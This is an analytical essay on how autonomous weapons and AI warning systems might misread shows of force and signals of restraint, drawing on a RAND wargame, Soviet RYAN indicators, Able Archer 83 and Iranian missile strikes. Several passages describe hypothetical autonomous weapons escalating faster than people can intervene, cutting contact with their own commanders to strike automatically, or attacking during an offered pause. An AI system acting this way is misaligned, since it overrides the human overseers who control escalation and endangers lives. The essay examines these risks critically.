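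Two other insights on RAND's list are that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones, and that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment. In the usual argument for crews, which Sacks traces to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, troops stationed abroad are like a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break to get in. Killing the troops makes it very hard for their government to stay out of the fight. The United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this purpose. An attacker has much less to fear from destroying a drone, and in the game China did attack unmanned targets first. But the allies responded severely enough to suggest that China had underestimated how much unmanned equipment can matter to its owner.

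### The grid of decisions and presence

Fukuda also describes a grid that RAND used to compare conflicts by whether mainly people or mainly machines make a force's decisions, and whether mainly people or mainly machines are physically present on the battlefield. He reports RAND's assessment of the two mixed cases, in which people decide and machines are present, or the reverse.

| | Mainly people present | Mainly machines present |
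|---|---|---|
| People decide | The traditional arrangement | Escalation less likely and miscalculation less costly (mostly Japan and the United States in the game) |
| Machines decide | Escalation extremely likely and miscalculation more costly (mostly China in the game) | The war among robots that Wong's team had imagined |

One dimension of the grid, whether people or machines make the decisions, affects how likely a force is to do something nobody planned, since decisions at machine speed leave people no time to intervene. The other, whether people are present, affects what happens after an attack. A government that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a submarine and its crew.

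This reasoning is plausible, but the game gives it little support. China combined machine decisions with human crews, while the allies combined human decisions with unmanned equipment, so the game can't show which factor caused the escalation. Chinese admirals might have launched the same missiles after losing the same submarine crew, whereas China would have had no dead sailors to avenge if it had kept its AI but sent an unmanned submarine. Separating the two effects would take a game for each of the four combinations, repeated with different players. China also differed from the allies in having announced at the start that it would impose its will on the region, and a side with that aim might escalate more whether people or machines make its decisions.

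Neither side fitted its place in the grid exactly. The allies had put their missile defences on full autonomy, and the American cyberattack had cut one of China's carriers off from its AI. One of the implications RAND lists in the report is that different mixes of people and machines "could" affect escalation.

According to Fukuda, the allies' combination of human decisions and unmanned forces made Japan and the United States less likely to escalate, but it also made them passive, and China decided when the conflict would grow. If human decision-making caused the passivity, governments have to choose between controlling escalation and keeping the initiative. An older simulation, played entirely by people, gives some reason to doubt that human decision-making was the cause.

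### What the game found and what the authors inferred

RAND's summary of the report lists insights from the wargame separately from implications for deterrence. The insights include the points about crews and autonomy settings and the observation that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The implications include a prediction about machines in general, that they "will likely be worse" at understanding human signalling, especially signals of de-escalation. They also include a suggestion that past cases of automated systems engaging friendly or civilian targets may hold lessons for more advanced systems.

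Fukuda's account of the moves fits this division. It describes no case in which a machine failed to recognise restraint offered by the other side. Apart from the final withdrawal, the players seem to have sent hardly any signals of restraint, so the game barely tested the part of the prediction that most concerned RAND. The prediction may still be right, but its support has to come from arguments about context, scarce data and programmed goals.

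Later writers have not always distinguished the game's results from the report's predictions outside the game. In 2023 Sacks wrote that wargames had "demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than people do, which makes their decisions harder to predict. He cited only page 66 of the RAND report for this, but Fukuda places the game on pages 39 to 58, so Sacks was presenting a prediction from outside the game as a demonstrated result. He did cite a page within the game, page 52, when he discussed switching a weapon to autonomous operation as a sign of determination. Fukuda was more careful and described machines' possible failure to understand signals as a general risk before he turned to the game.

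The finding about speed more plausibly comes from the game, but it is hard to match with particular moves. Fukuda attributes the escalation mainly to the Americans' failure to understand the blockade and to the ease of attacking unmanned equipment. Neither cause requires speed, and a blockade, a submarine campaign and a search for submarines would normally take days or weeks, which leaves plenty of time for a telephone call. Fast reactions may have played a part when China shot down the anti-submarine aircraft, but Fukuda doesn't say so. Wong's broader statement in the RAND interview, that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, fits the moves better.

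### A similar game without machines

Six years earlier, the Long Term Strategy Group, a research firm under contract to the Pentagon, had simulated a war between the same three countries. The firm's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014) describes eight hours of play, covering about three weeks of a conflict set in 2020. The players were the firm's staff, university researchers and military officers, and people made all the decisions. The scenario began just after China had seized two Japanese islands.

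Signals went wrong in this game too. China moved some of its DF-31 intercontinental missiles out of their bases and into hiding to protect them. American intelligence detected the movement, but the American players misread it as a signal of resolve and responded by sending ballistic missile submarines out of port. China later sent its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a deliberate signal of resolve, but the American players never learned of it because the move went undetected.

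The two sides also misjudged each other's limits. China avoided attacking American forces, without realising that one of its missile attacks on other targets was already enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's red line.

The alliance lost the initiative in this simulation as well. China carried out operations it had planned in advance while Japan and the United States argued. Japan wanted to draw the United States into the fighting quickly to save Japanese citizens on the islands, but the American players insisted that Japan fight first. The Long Term Strategy Group attributed the delay to the allies' different objectives. The passivity that Fukuda noticed in RAND's game might therefore have resulted as much from alliance politics as from human control of weapons.

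The two games had different scenarios, players and rules, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, the older one shows that a war game between China, Japan and the United States can produce misread signals and unexpected escalation without any AI. RAND's game had no human-only version, so it cannot establish that machines made the escalation worse than it would have been with people alone.

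### How far a single game can be trusted

RAND called its report exploratory, and Fukuda warned that wargames depend on who takes part. Their caution is justified, because a single game could escalate even if only one in twenty games like it would. One game that ends in a missile attack therefore shows that players can reach that outcome under those rules, but it provides almost no evidence about how often they would, and even less about whether machines make the outcome more likely.

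Games are better at revealing possibilities that their designers missed. Wong cites Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Her own team had considered that a war among robots might be bloodless, then watched the players go from unmanned losses to human deaths. This one game revealed a path to escalation that planners can look for elsewhere. The reasons players give may be more useful than the outcome. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, describes wargame data as fundamentally human and argues that the value of a game played only once or twice lies partly in things other than the players' decisions. In RAND's game, the Americans' bewilderment at the blockade is therefore more informative than China's victory.

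Some specialists doubt that games about combat should address deterrence. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that military and political questions require such different information that a single game can hardly explore both rigorously. This objection seems to apply at least partly to RAND's game, which combined missile attacks and submarine hunts with questions about resolve. The players' willingness to risk simulated lives may be a poor guide to what a real cabinet would do.

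Individual wargames can also support opposite conclusions. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI system and a group of people each played the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI was more cautious. China invaded when it faced the AI but backed down when it faced the people, whose early moves had been more aggressive. Based on that game, a government might worry that an AI would be too restrained to deter an adversary.

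The RAND report recommended more games, at both the operational and the strategic level, and an assessment of how likely new weapons are to cause escalation before anyone fields them. Some later games have had stronger designs. The crisis games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, held in early 2023, were a randomised controlled trial, so researchers could trace differences in the players' decisions to what the organisers had told them. Those games varied how much experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI, so they tested how people respond to machines, not how machines interpret people.

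## Alerts, deployments and exercises read as preparations for attack

A show of force is especially hard to read because the steps that make it convincing, such as moving bombers forward, loading weapons and calling crews back from leave, would also help a government strike. The government could leave out steps that only an attacker needs, such as stocking field hospitals, but an opponent that noticed might conclude that the government was bluffing. A government that badly wants its warning to be believed therefore has more reason to make it look like preparation for an attack.

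Attackers can disguise their preparations as exercises. Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the Soviet Union used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In early 2022 Russia said that its troops in Belarus were there for an exercise, then used them to invade Ukraine. Official explanations are therefore of limited help, since an attacker will give the same one as a government holding a genuine exercise. Some displays come with no explanation, such as the American nuclear alert of 1969, which Washington wanted Moscow to notice. Whoever interprets these signals risks provoking a needless war by treating every exercise as an attack, or being caught by surprise by never doing so.

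### Laird's prediction

The last of four dangers Burgess Laird listed in his June 2020 commentary for RAND is that autonomous weapons might take a signal of resolve solely as preparation for an attack. The word "solely" is important because the mistake he describes is ignoring every other explanation. A weapon can correctly treat an attack as somewhat more likely after a deployment, because deployments do sometimes come before attacks.

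He gives no example of it, and he concedes that signals are already hard to interpret when people make all the decisions. An earlier item on his list would make the problem worse. A state facing weapons that can decide at machine speed may fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. If a show of force consists of such weapons, the other side must interpret a more alarming signal in less time.

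*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) imagines an American fighter and four autonomous drones flying through a zone that China has declared over disputed islands. A Chinese drone harasses them. One of the American drones judges that the fighter is in imminent danger and, because it is too close to shoot, rams the Chinese aircraft. A human pilot might have recognised the harassment as pressure to leave. Leys expects both governments to stay calmer than if a pilot had died, but also to send more patrols because they would be risking fewer lives. He concludes that such crises may become more likely but less dangerous.

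In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it first, which starts a war. The clash destroys both machines and their records, so nobody can find out why either acted as it did. Leys also considers weapons stationed in South Korea that, if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, would cut off contact with their own commanders and strike automatically. He warns that a large military exercise could set them off.

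These cases are invented and show only that the prediction is coherent. There is no clear public example of an autonomous weapon mistaking a show of force for an attack. The nearest historical evidence comes from people, some of whom had rules to follow and some of whom did not.

### RYAN and its list of indicators

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that their main task was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as RYAN, the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute, the KGB cabled its stations abroad in February 1983 with a list of what to look for. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They were also to watch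 the institutions that would manage a nuclear war and report at least every two weeks. The KGB warned that an attack would probably come under the guise of manoeuvres or training, so officers could not take an exercise by itself as reassurance.

A later and much longer list survives in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It includes an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, officials who suddenly leave dinners and balls, headquarters staffs that move to reserve command posts, and crews that load nuclear bombs onto aircraft not normally on alert. The main political and military tasks it sets are all to uncover preparations for an attack or the order to launch one, and none is to establish that a build-up is only a display.

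The list is also inconsistent about exercises. Under one item, officers must look for units kept at higher readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". Under another, they must look for unusual activity at NATO headquarters, but only when it is not part of a large command exercise. The same week of work at the same headquarters could therefore be suspicious under the first item and innocent under the second. A human analyst can resolve the conflict by asking what kind of exercise it is, but a program that applied the items literally would need another rule.

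Long lists of indicators also produce false alarms by chance. The KGB eventually settled on 292 indicators, according to Miles. If nobody was planning an attack and each indicator appeared on one day in a hundred, an observer would still see about three of them on an average day.

Exercises make this worse because they set off many indicators together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that ten indicators appear at once, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. A system that treats the indicators as independent evidence doubles the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, and puts the chance of an attack at about 9%. But if the ten always appear together, because a single exercise or mobilisation produces them all, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 2 in 10,000.

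Some of the people in charge understood that the list could mislead them. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records an August 1984 meeting at which Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, warned East German colleagues about "not getting deceived" by the large number of measures on the list. He added that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not set off every indicator. He wanted to keep only the measures that an attacker could not do without, and to rely on the list only where spies could not obtain evidence of the political decision to attack. The National Security Archive attributes the warning about deception to Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, but Wolf's own note attributes it to Shapkin. The warning carries more weight coming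 from Shapkin, because his service ran the programme.

Keeping only the steps an attack requires is a sensible change. If even one of them has not been taken, an attack is not imminent. But a step that has been taken is weaker evidence that an attack is coming, because a government that wants to look serious can take it too.

### The computer model

Writers on AI are interested in RYAN largely because it involved a computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the computer using a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House. Soviet specialists had built a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators that agents reported from abroad. It soon produced unwelcome results, including an estimate that Soviet power had declined to 45% of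 American power by 1984. The National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2014), quotes a similar description by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, of a large model in the defence ministry that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and even psychological factors.

The 45% figure is an estimate of relative strength. Soviet leaders who believed it might have become more nervous about everything NATO did, but they could not have used it to tell whether a particular exercise was a cover for war. Neither account records the model receiving news of an exercise and returning a warning, so neither supports treating it as an early AI system that misread a signal.

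Miles doubts that RYAN was working at all in 1983. He describes it as a research project on the use of computers in intelligence, housed in a KGB research institute. The services involved were still arguing about which indicators to include. A month before Able Archer 83, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. Wolf's note supports Miles's view, because it shows that the KGB did not create a dedicated RYAN division until July 1984 and was still planning how to staff its round-the-clock watch. Many officials also distrusted computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, said that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought a Soviet system would deserve the same scepticism.

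### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staffs rehearse decisions and messages with few troops in the field. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. It did so every year, but Jones and colleagues list several features that might have looked alarming. Staffs moved to an alternate war headquarters and tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Messages simulated raising forces through the alert levels to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. In a related exercise, 170 flights had brought 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. According to the National Security Archive, variations like these matched indicators that Soviet intelligence had defined.

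Miles reports that the White House also kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the NATO exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. An observer has to know who would take part in a real nuclear decision to recognize their absence as a signal.

The Soviet military reacted strongly. The advisory board counted more than 36 intelligence flights, considerably more than during earlier exercises. The air forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, suspended almost all other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack. On 19 November the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were increasingly hard to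 distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. He had a political reason to say so publicly, since Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. But a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff repeated the point the following February, which suggests it was more than propaganda.

Miles thinks the danger of Able Archer is largely a myth. He found that East German and Czechoslovak reports, written for their own officials, described the exercise calmly. One East German overview, written with advance knowledge of the script, explained that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognise a real order. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November,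 the day the exercise moved to nuclear use and when a hidden attack would have been most likely.

Miles also observes that the claim of a near-war depends heavily on Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent KGB telegram about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and that important discussions took place at his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's security detail recalled no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met without him in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

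The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Both cite Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, who said that his forces went on combat alert knowing that NATO was holding an exercise, but could not entirely rule out a strike. The record is consistent with the Soviet military taking precautions against an attack it did not expect. That is roughly how a military should respond to an ambiguous signal, although moving nuclear weapons is an alarming precaution.

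So Able Archer gives little support to claims like the one War on the Rocks cited from the website Defense One in 2021, that computer models had brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. It is more useful as evidence about reporting rules. Gordievsky said that KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Such a rule removes the officer's judgment from the report, so headquarters could learn that a car park was busy but not that there was a reception that evening. An automated system that forwarded every match on its list of indicators would have the same fault, but in this case people produced it without such a system.

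Information from outside the list reassured Soviet-bloc observers. They had reports from earlier years, and East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who saw no sign of preparations for war. A machine could use such information if someone supplied it, but the episode does not show how well it would do.

On the American side, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw evidence that Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert and decided not to raise the American alert in response. The advisory board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how nervous Moscow might be. A program built to match the other side's alert level would have given Soviet observers another possible sign of attack, and they might have responded in turn. If Miles is right about their mood, they would probably have tolerated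 it. Still, two rule-following systems could plausibly keep raising each other's alert levels in this way without either one malfunctioning.

### The depth charges above submarine B-59

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy tried to use a coded message to get Soviet submarines to surface near its blockade line without a fight. A ship would drop four or five small practice depth charges and transmit a sonar signal that meant "rise to surface". Washington sent this procedure to Moscow, but Soviet submariners later said they had never received it.

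On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice charges and hand grenades around B-59, a diesel submarine that carried one nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have disputed that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov himself thought the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to it.

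In either version, the crew heard explosions and had no way to know they were an instruction. An observer can infer American interest in a place from a fleet of carriers, but has to know the code to understand small explosions near a hull as "come up and identify yourselves". More experience of war would not have helped the crew and might have made an attack seem more likely.

A machine with the code would have identified the charges as signals immediately, but a machine without it, following the rule that explosions near the hull mean an attack, would have reached the wrong conclusion just as fast. The officers also lacked the code, but they could doubt their first interpretation, argue about it and surface to look. This is some evidence that human hesitation is useful, though it comes from a single submarine, and the heat and exhaustion that may have led Savitsky to think of war would not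 affect a computer. No software interpreted anything on B-59, so the case cannot show how a trained system would have weighed the explosions against other evidence. It does show that a signaling code works only if the recipient has it, whether that recipient is a machine or a person.

### How current software infers intent

Modern software doesn't need anyone to write out a list of indicators. Researchers, many of them in China, have published models that learn to infer what an aircraft is about to do from its track. The input is usually a series of snapshots that record its speed, altitude, heading and distance, and often whether its radar or jamming equipment is on. A neural network designed for sequences compares the series with patterns it learned in training and gives each possible intention a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

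probability of an intention = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all intentions

Suppose a model with only three labels scores an approaching aircraft at 3 for attack, 1 for surveillance and 0 for retreat. The softmax formula converts these scores to 84.4% for attack, 11.4% for surveillance and 4.2% for retreat. The percentages always add up to 100%, even if the aircraft bears little resemblance to anything in the training data. Unless the designers add an "unknown" category or a separate test for unfamiliar cases, the model cannot indicate that the flight is something else.

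The choice of labels therefore matters. A typical set for aircraft consists of attack, penetration of defences, feint, reconnaissance, surveillance, electronic jamming and retreat. None of these is a warning or a show of force. A feint comes closest, because the aircraft acts as if it will attack and then does not. But a feint is meant to deceive an enemy about where the real attack will come, while a show of force works only if the opponent understands it. A commander who is told "feint" would probably look for an attack from another direction. The 2026 evidential-reasoning model mentioned earlier at least avoids that confusion, because its only labels are attacking and non-attacking.

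The training data usually come from simulated combat, labelled by experts or by the simulation's own script. Reported accuracy is often above 90%, but this measures agreement with the labels on further simulated flights of the same kinds. The simulated battles don't include flights towards a coast meant to impress a government, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how the model would classify a bomber on such a flight. Published work on ships has a different bias. Much of it uses the positions that vessels broadcast for safety and looks for smuggling, illegal fishing or odd routes, but warships often stop broadcasting when their movements are most interesting.

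Adding shows of force to the simulations would help only up to a point. A bomber on a demonstration flight and a bomber on a raid can fly the same route at the same height until one turns back. Before the turn, no amount of training would let a model tell them apart from their tracks alone. It would need other inputs, such as a diplomatic warning from the day before or the absence of the tanker aircraft that a longer mission would require.

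This supports Laird's prediction for a weapon that relies on little besides such a model. But the published models are research prototypes, and a deployed weapon might have more information.

### Automated warning of a change in posture

Another kind of software, used for anomaly detection, learns what is normal at bases and ports across a region and flags departures from it. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas explains that image-recognition programs could spot unusual movements of troops or equipment, and that sensors could classify an adversary's behaviour by themselves. She warns that such a system might produce "a picture of escalation" only because it has misinterpreted what people were doing.

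In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, described a series of US military trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. One of his examples was software that learns the usual number of cars in a car park at a rival's site and alerts analysts when the number jumps. He hoped this would give commanders days of warning, and said that people would still make the decisions. The KGB had wanted its officers to count cars at the White House for much the same reason. The American software's main improvement is that it first learns what is normal, which would remove many of the false alarms that a fixed list of warning signs produces.

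The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the experiments in 2023 and continued the series. Little public information exists about how well the alerts work. Puscas says outsiders also cannot tell how far states have brought AI into nuclear command and communications, because governments do not disclose it. She expects nuclear-armed states to move slowly there because the technology is still too vulnerable and unpredictable.

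A show of force is meant to be unusual, so a good anomaly detector should flag nearly every one. An alert reporting only that forty more aircraft than usual are at a base is not a misreading. It becomes a misreading if the system's designers label every large anomaly as preparation for an attack, or if an alert automatically raises the readiness of their own country's forces. The risk therefore depends a good deal on how alerts are worded and what procedures follow them, both of which are much easier to change than a neural network.

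### Whether more data and time would help

Supporters of automated warning can fairly reply to Laird that exercises are common even though wars are rare, so the data on this kind of signal mostly lack examples of attacks. NATO held Able Archer every year, and reports on earlier rounds helped Warsaw Pact analysts to recognise the one in 1983. From decades of such records, a system would learn that large exercises almost always end with the troops going home.

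Longer observation can help even more if it reveals steps that a display rarely includes. In the invented example of a surge of aircraft, the chance of an attack after the surge was 6.5%. Suppose that analysts then look for supplies of blood near the front, which they expect in 60% of attacks but in only 5% of other cases. If they find the blood, the chance of an attack rises to

(0.065 × 0.60) / (0.065 × 0.60 + 0.935 × 0.05) = 45%

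If they look properly and find none, it falls to about 3%. One well-chosen observation changes the estimate more than many extra pictures of aircraft would.

Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials also treated blood supplies as a sign of preparation for war. In January 2022 they told reporters that Russia had moved some close to the border. This makes the KGB's interest in blood banks look more reasonable, though its officers apparently had no good measure of how often the indicator appeared in peacetime. French military intelligence still thought an invasion unlikely because it would do Russia so much damage, which was a judgment about Russian leaders rather than the satellite evidence.

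More data does not always help. A government that learns which step its opponent is watching for can take that step to make a bluff more convincing. If displays of force came with blood supplies as often as attacks did, finding blood supplies would leave the estimated probability of attack at 6.5%. Past exercises can also make preparations for a real attack look routine. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the build-up for another exercise. An AI system trained on the same history could easily have made the same mistake.

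The last difficulty is that there may be too little time to check what a signal means. Analysts watching an army gather over several weeks can wait for another satellite pass or ask a diplomat what is going on. A ship's defences can't do this when an aircraft is two minutes away, and neither can a government that believes it will lose its forces if it waits. More data and patience are a fairly convincing answer for warning systems in a slow crisis, but they help much less with the autonomous weapons Laird had in mind, unless those weapons have orders to hold fire until the other side shoots.

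## Pauses and limited strikes read as opportunities to attack

A government that wants to calm a crisis may pause its attacks, withdraw troops, hold back a response it has threatened or keep a strike deliberately small. These are restraint signals, which are acts or decisions not to act that are meant to show that a state could do more harm and is choosing not to. They are easy to miss because they often consist of something that does not happen. For example, radar can detect aircraft taking off but cannot detect that a government kept others on the ground as a gesture. To notice restraint, an observer needs some expectation of what the sender would otherwise have done, and then has to explain why it did less. The sender may want to stop fighting, but it may also be short of ammunition, regrouping or waiting for better weather.

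### Laird's prediction about reduced activity

RAND's wargame report identified de-escalation as the kind of signal that would be hardest for machines to interpret. In his commentary for RAND, Laird describes a possible case in which an adversary reduces its operations, perhaps to make room for diplomacy, and autonomous weapons built to exploit every tactical opening treat the reduction as a chance to intensify their attacks.

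The weapon might misread the pause as weakness, or it might recognise restraint and attack anyway because of its objective. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacking during a lull gains 10 points, and that if the lull is an offer to negotiate, attacking also destroys a chance of peace worth 60. If p is the probability that the lull is an offer, then

value of attacking = 10 − 60p

A commander who weighs both effects should hold fire once p exceeds one in six. A weapon whose objective counts only the 10 points will attack regardless of p, so even a perfect estimate of p would not change its behavior.

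Engineers could test whether a weapon misreads a pause or has the wrong objective by telling it, in a simulation, that the pause is a genuine offer. If it then holds fire, it had misread the signal, but if it still attacks, it needs a different objective. Laird writes that the weapon might "read" the lull as an opportunity, but he mostly describes the second fault, because an enemy that has relaxed is easier to hit and the lull really is an opportunity. In general, restraint is more believable when it leaves the sender more vulnerable, but that vulnerability also makes an attack more tempting.

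### Ain al-Asad, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for the American killing of Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CSIS's *Uncomfortable Lessons*, a reassessment by Ian Williams published a month later, puts the number of missiles at 15 to 22. Eleven hit the Ain al-Asad base, according to The National's *One year on Iran's Al Asad missile attacks in Iraq*.

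Iran warned the Iraqi government about 90 minutes before the first salvo. The missiles struck at about 1:30 a.m., but personnel had begun moving into shelters at around 11 p.m., before Iran's message would have reached Baghdad. The National credits a warning through Iraq with giving soldiers hours to evacuate, which is doubtful given this timing. Williams gives most of the credit to American intelligence, which had spotted the preparations earlier.

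President Trump said that day that no Americans had been harmed and the bases had suffered "only minimal damage" (RFE/RL, 2020). According to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, both governments then signalled publicly and through back channels that they wanted to de-escalate. But the missiles had hit sleeping quarters and aircraft hangars and cut the link between drone pilots and their aircraft. The Pentagon eventually counted 109 people with traumatic brain injuries, according to the International Crisis Group.

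Whether Iran tried to spare lives is still debatable. Williams at first thought it had, then changed his mind. He reasoned that nobody trying to avoid deaths would aim at sleeping quarters in the middle of the night. The missiles also came in waves, some more than an hour apart, which could have drawn defenders out of their shelters before the next one, and the base commander believed the gaps were meant to do this. Williams also thought Iran might have warned Baghdad mainly to protect its relations with Iraq. However, the Washington Institute's *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran* quotes Hossein Dehghan, a military adviser to Iran's supreme leader, who said days after Soleimani's death that the retaliation must be proportionate and must not lead to war. These accounts are compatible, since Iran could have wanted a limited exchange and accepted that some Americans might die in it.

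American leaders underestimated the effects of the Iranian missile attack, so they responded with restraint. If one missile had hit an occupied shelter, they might have seen the same Iranian decision as the start of a war.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

The restraint was clearer five years later. On 23 June 2025, two days after American aircraft bombed its nuclear facilities, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid* reports that Iran said it had launched 14 missiles, one for each American bomb. Trump said that defences had intercepted 13 and let the other go because it threatened nothing. Qatar's figures, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, add up to 19: seven intercepted over the Gulf, eleven over Doha, and one that landed on an empty part of the base. If Qatar's count is right,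 Iran fired more missiles than the Americans had dropped bombs, and observers could have learned that it meant to match the number only from its statement.

Iran's missile attack on a U.S. base in Qatar hurt nobody, and the base had already been evacuated. *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (Axios, 2025) cites sources who said that both Qatar and the Trump administration knew of the attack beforehand. It is less certain who warned Qatar. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) says that Iran did, but Qatar said that it heard from Washington and not directly from Iran. Two days after the attack, according to The Washington Times (2025), Trump said that the Iranians had asked whether one o'clock would suit him.

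In the statement quoted by Michigan Public (2025), Trump called the attack a "very weak response", thanked Iran for the early notice, and hoped it could now move towards peace. He had plainly noticed the restraint. By "weak" he may have meant only that the attack did little damage, but Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) reports that some observers took Iran's limited reply for hesitation or a lack of capability. The NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* recounts that on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a joint attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then struck across the region, and the scale of those strikes showed that it had been holding back before.

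The misreading was at most one cause of the war. Chatham House also blames American hopes that the Iranian government would collapse or give in. Iran's restraint also served a military purpose, since it kept missiles in reserve and may have let Iran study how American and Israeli defences responded. Still, the episode seems to have changed Iran's behaviour. The Stimson Center's *Iran Isn't Flailing, It's Executing a Coercive Risk Strategy* argues that Tehran had signalled restraint by announcing its April 2024 attack on Israel in advance, was struck again anyway, and concluded that restraint does not deter unless the other side returns it. CSIS's *Iran’s War Strategy* describes Iran abandoning calibrated retaliation in 2026 for open escalation. If a state keeps missing signals of restraint, whether it relies on people or machines to read them, its opponent may stop sending them.

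### What missile tracks could reveal

American satellites detected the 2020 missiles in flight. Such tracking data show how many missiles there are, where they came from and roughly where they will land. That is enough for a missile defence system such as Iron Dome, but not for a system that recommends how to retaliate.

At Ain al-Asad, the tracks would have shown missiles heading for a base with about 1,500 American troops, but not the message to Baghdad or the troops in their shelters. A system could not have told from the tracks whether an hour of quiet between waves meant the attack was over. At Al Udeid, a system would have needed to know how many bombs the United States had dropped to see any significance in 14 missiles. It would also have needed to know about the evacuation to see why an attack on a huge base might not be meant to kill anyone.

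A system with records of recent launches could at least have worked out that the Al Udeid attack was small, because Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel the same month. But a state that is running out of missiles also fires few of them. Suppose restraint and weakness start out equally likely, and each would produce the same small salvo. The salvo then leaves the odds where they were. Now suppose that a state holding back gives advance notice 60% of the time, while a weak state doing its worst gives notice only 5% of the time, because notice throws away surprise. If notice arrives, the probability of restraint becomes

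0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%

So the most useful evidence was a diplomatic message rather than the tracks. Even the message would not have fully settled what Iran intended. Williams knew about the warning to Baghdad and still came to doubt that Iran had meant to spare anyone.

### The bombing pauses in Vietnam

People had far more than missile tracks to go on in Vietnam, and restraint signals still failed there repeatedly, for several different reasons.

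In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam for several days. The Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduce his message to the American ambassador in Saigon. Johnson wanted the pause to lead to either peace or more military action, depending on how the communists reacted. He planned to tell Moscow and Hanoi privately and to announce the pause only after it ended. He gave up little by pausing, because the air force could finish nearly all of that week's planned raids beforehand. Washington also ordered more reconnaissance flights over the North and more bombing in the South.

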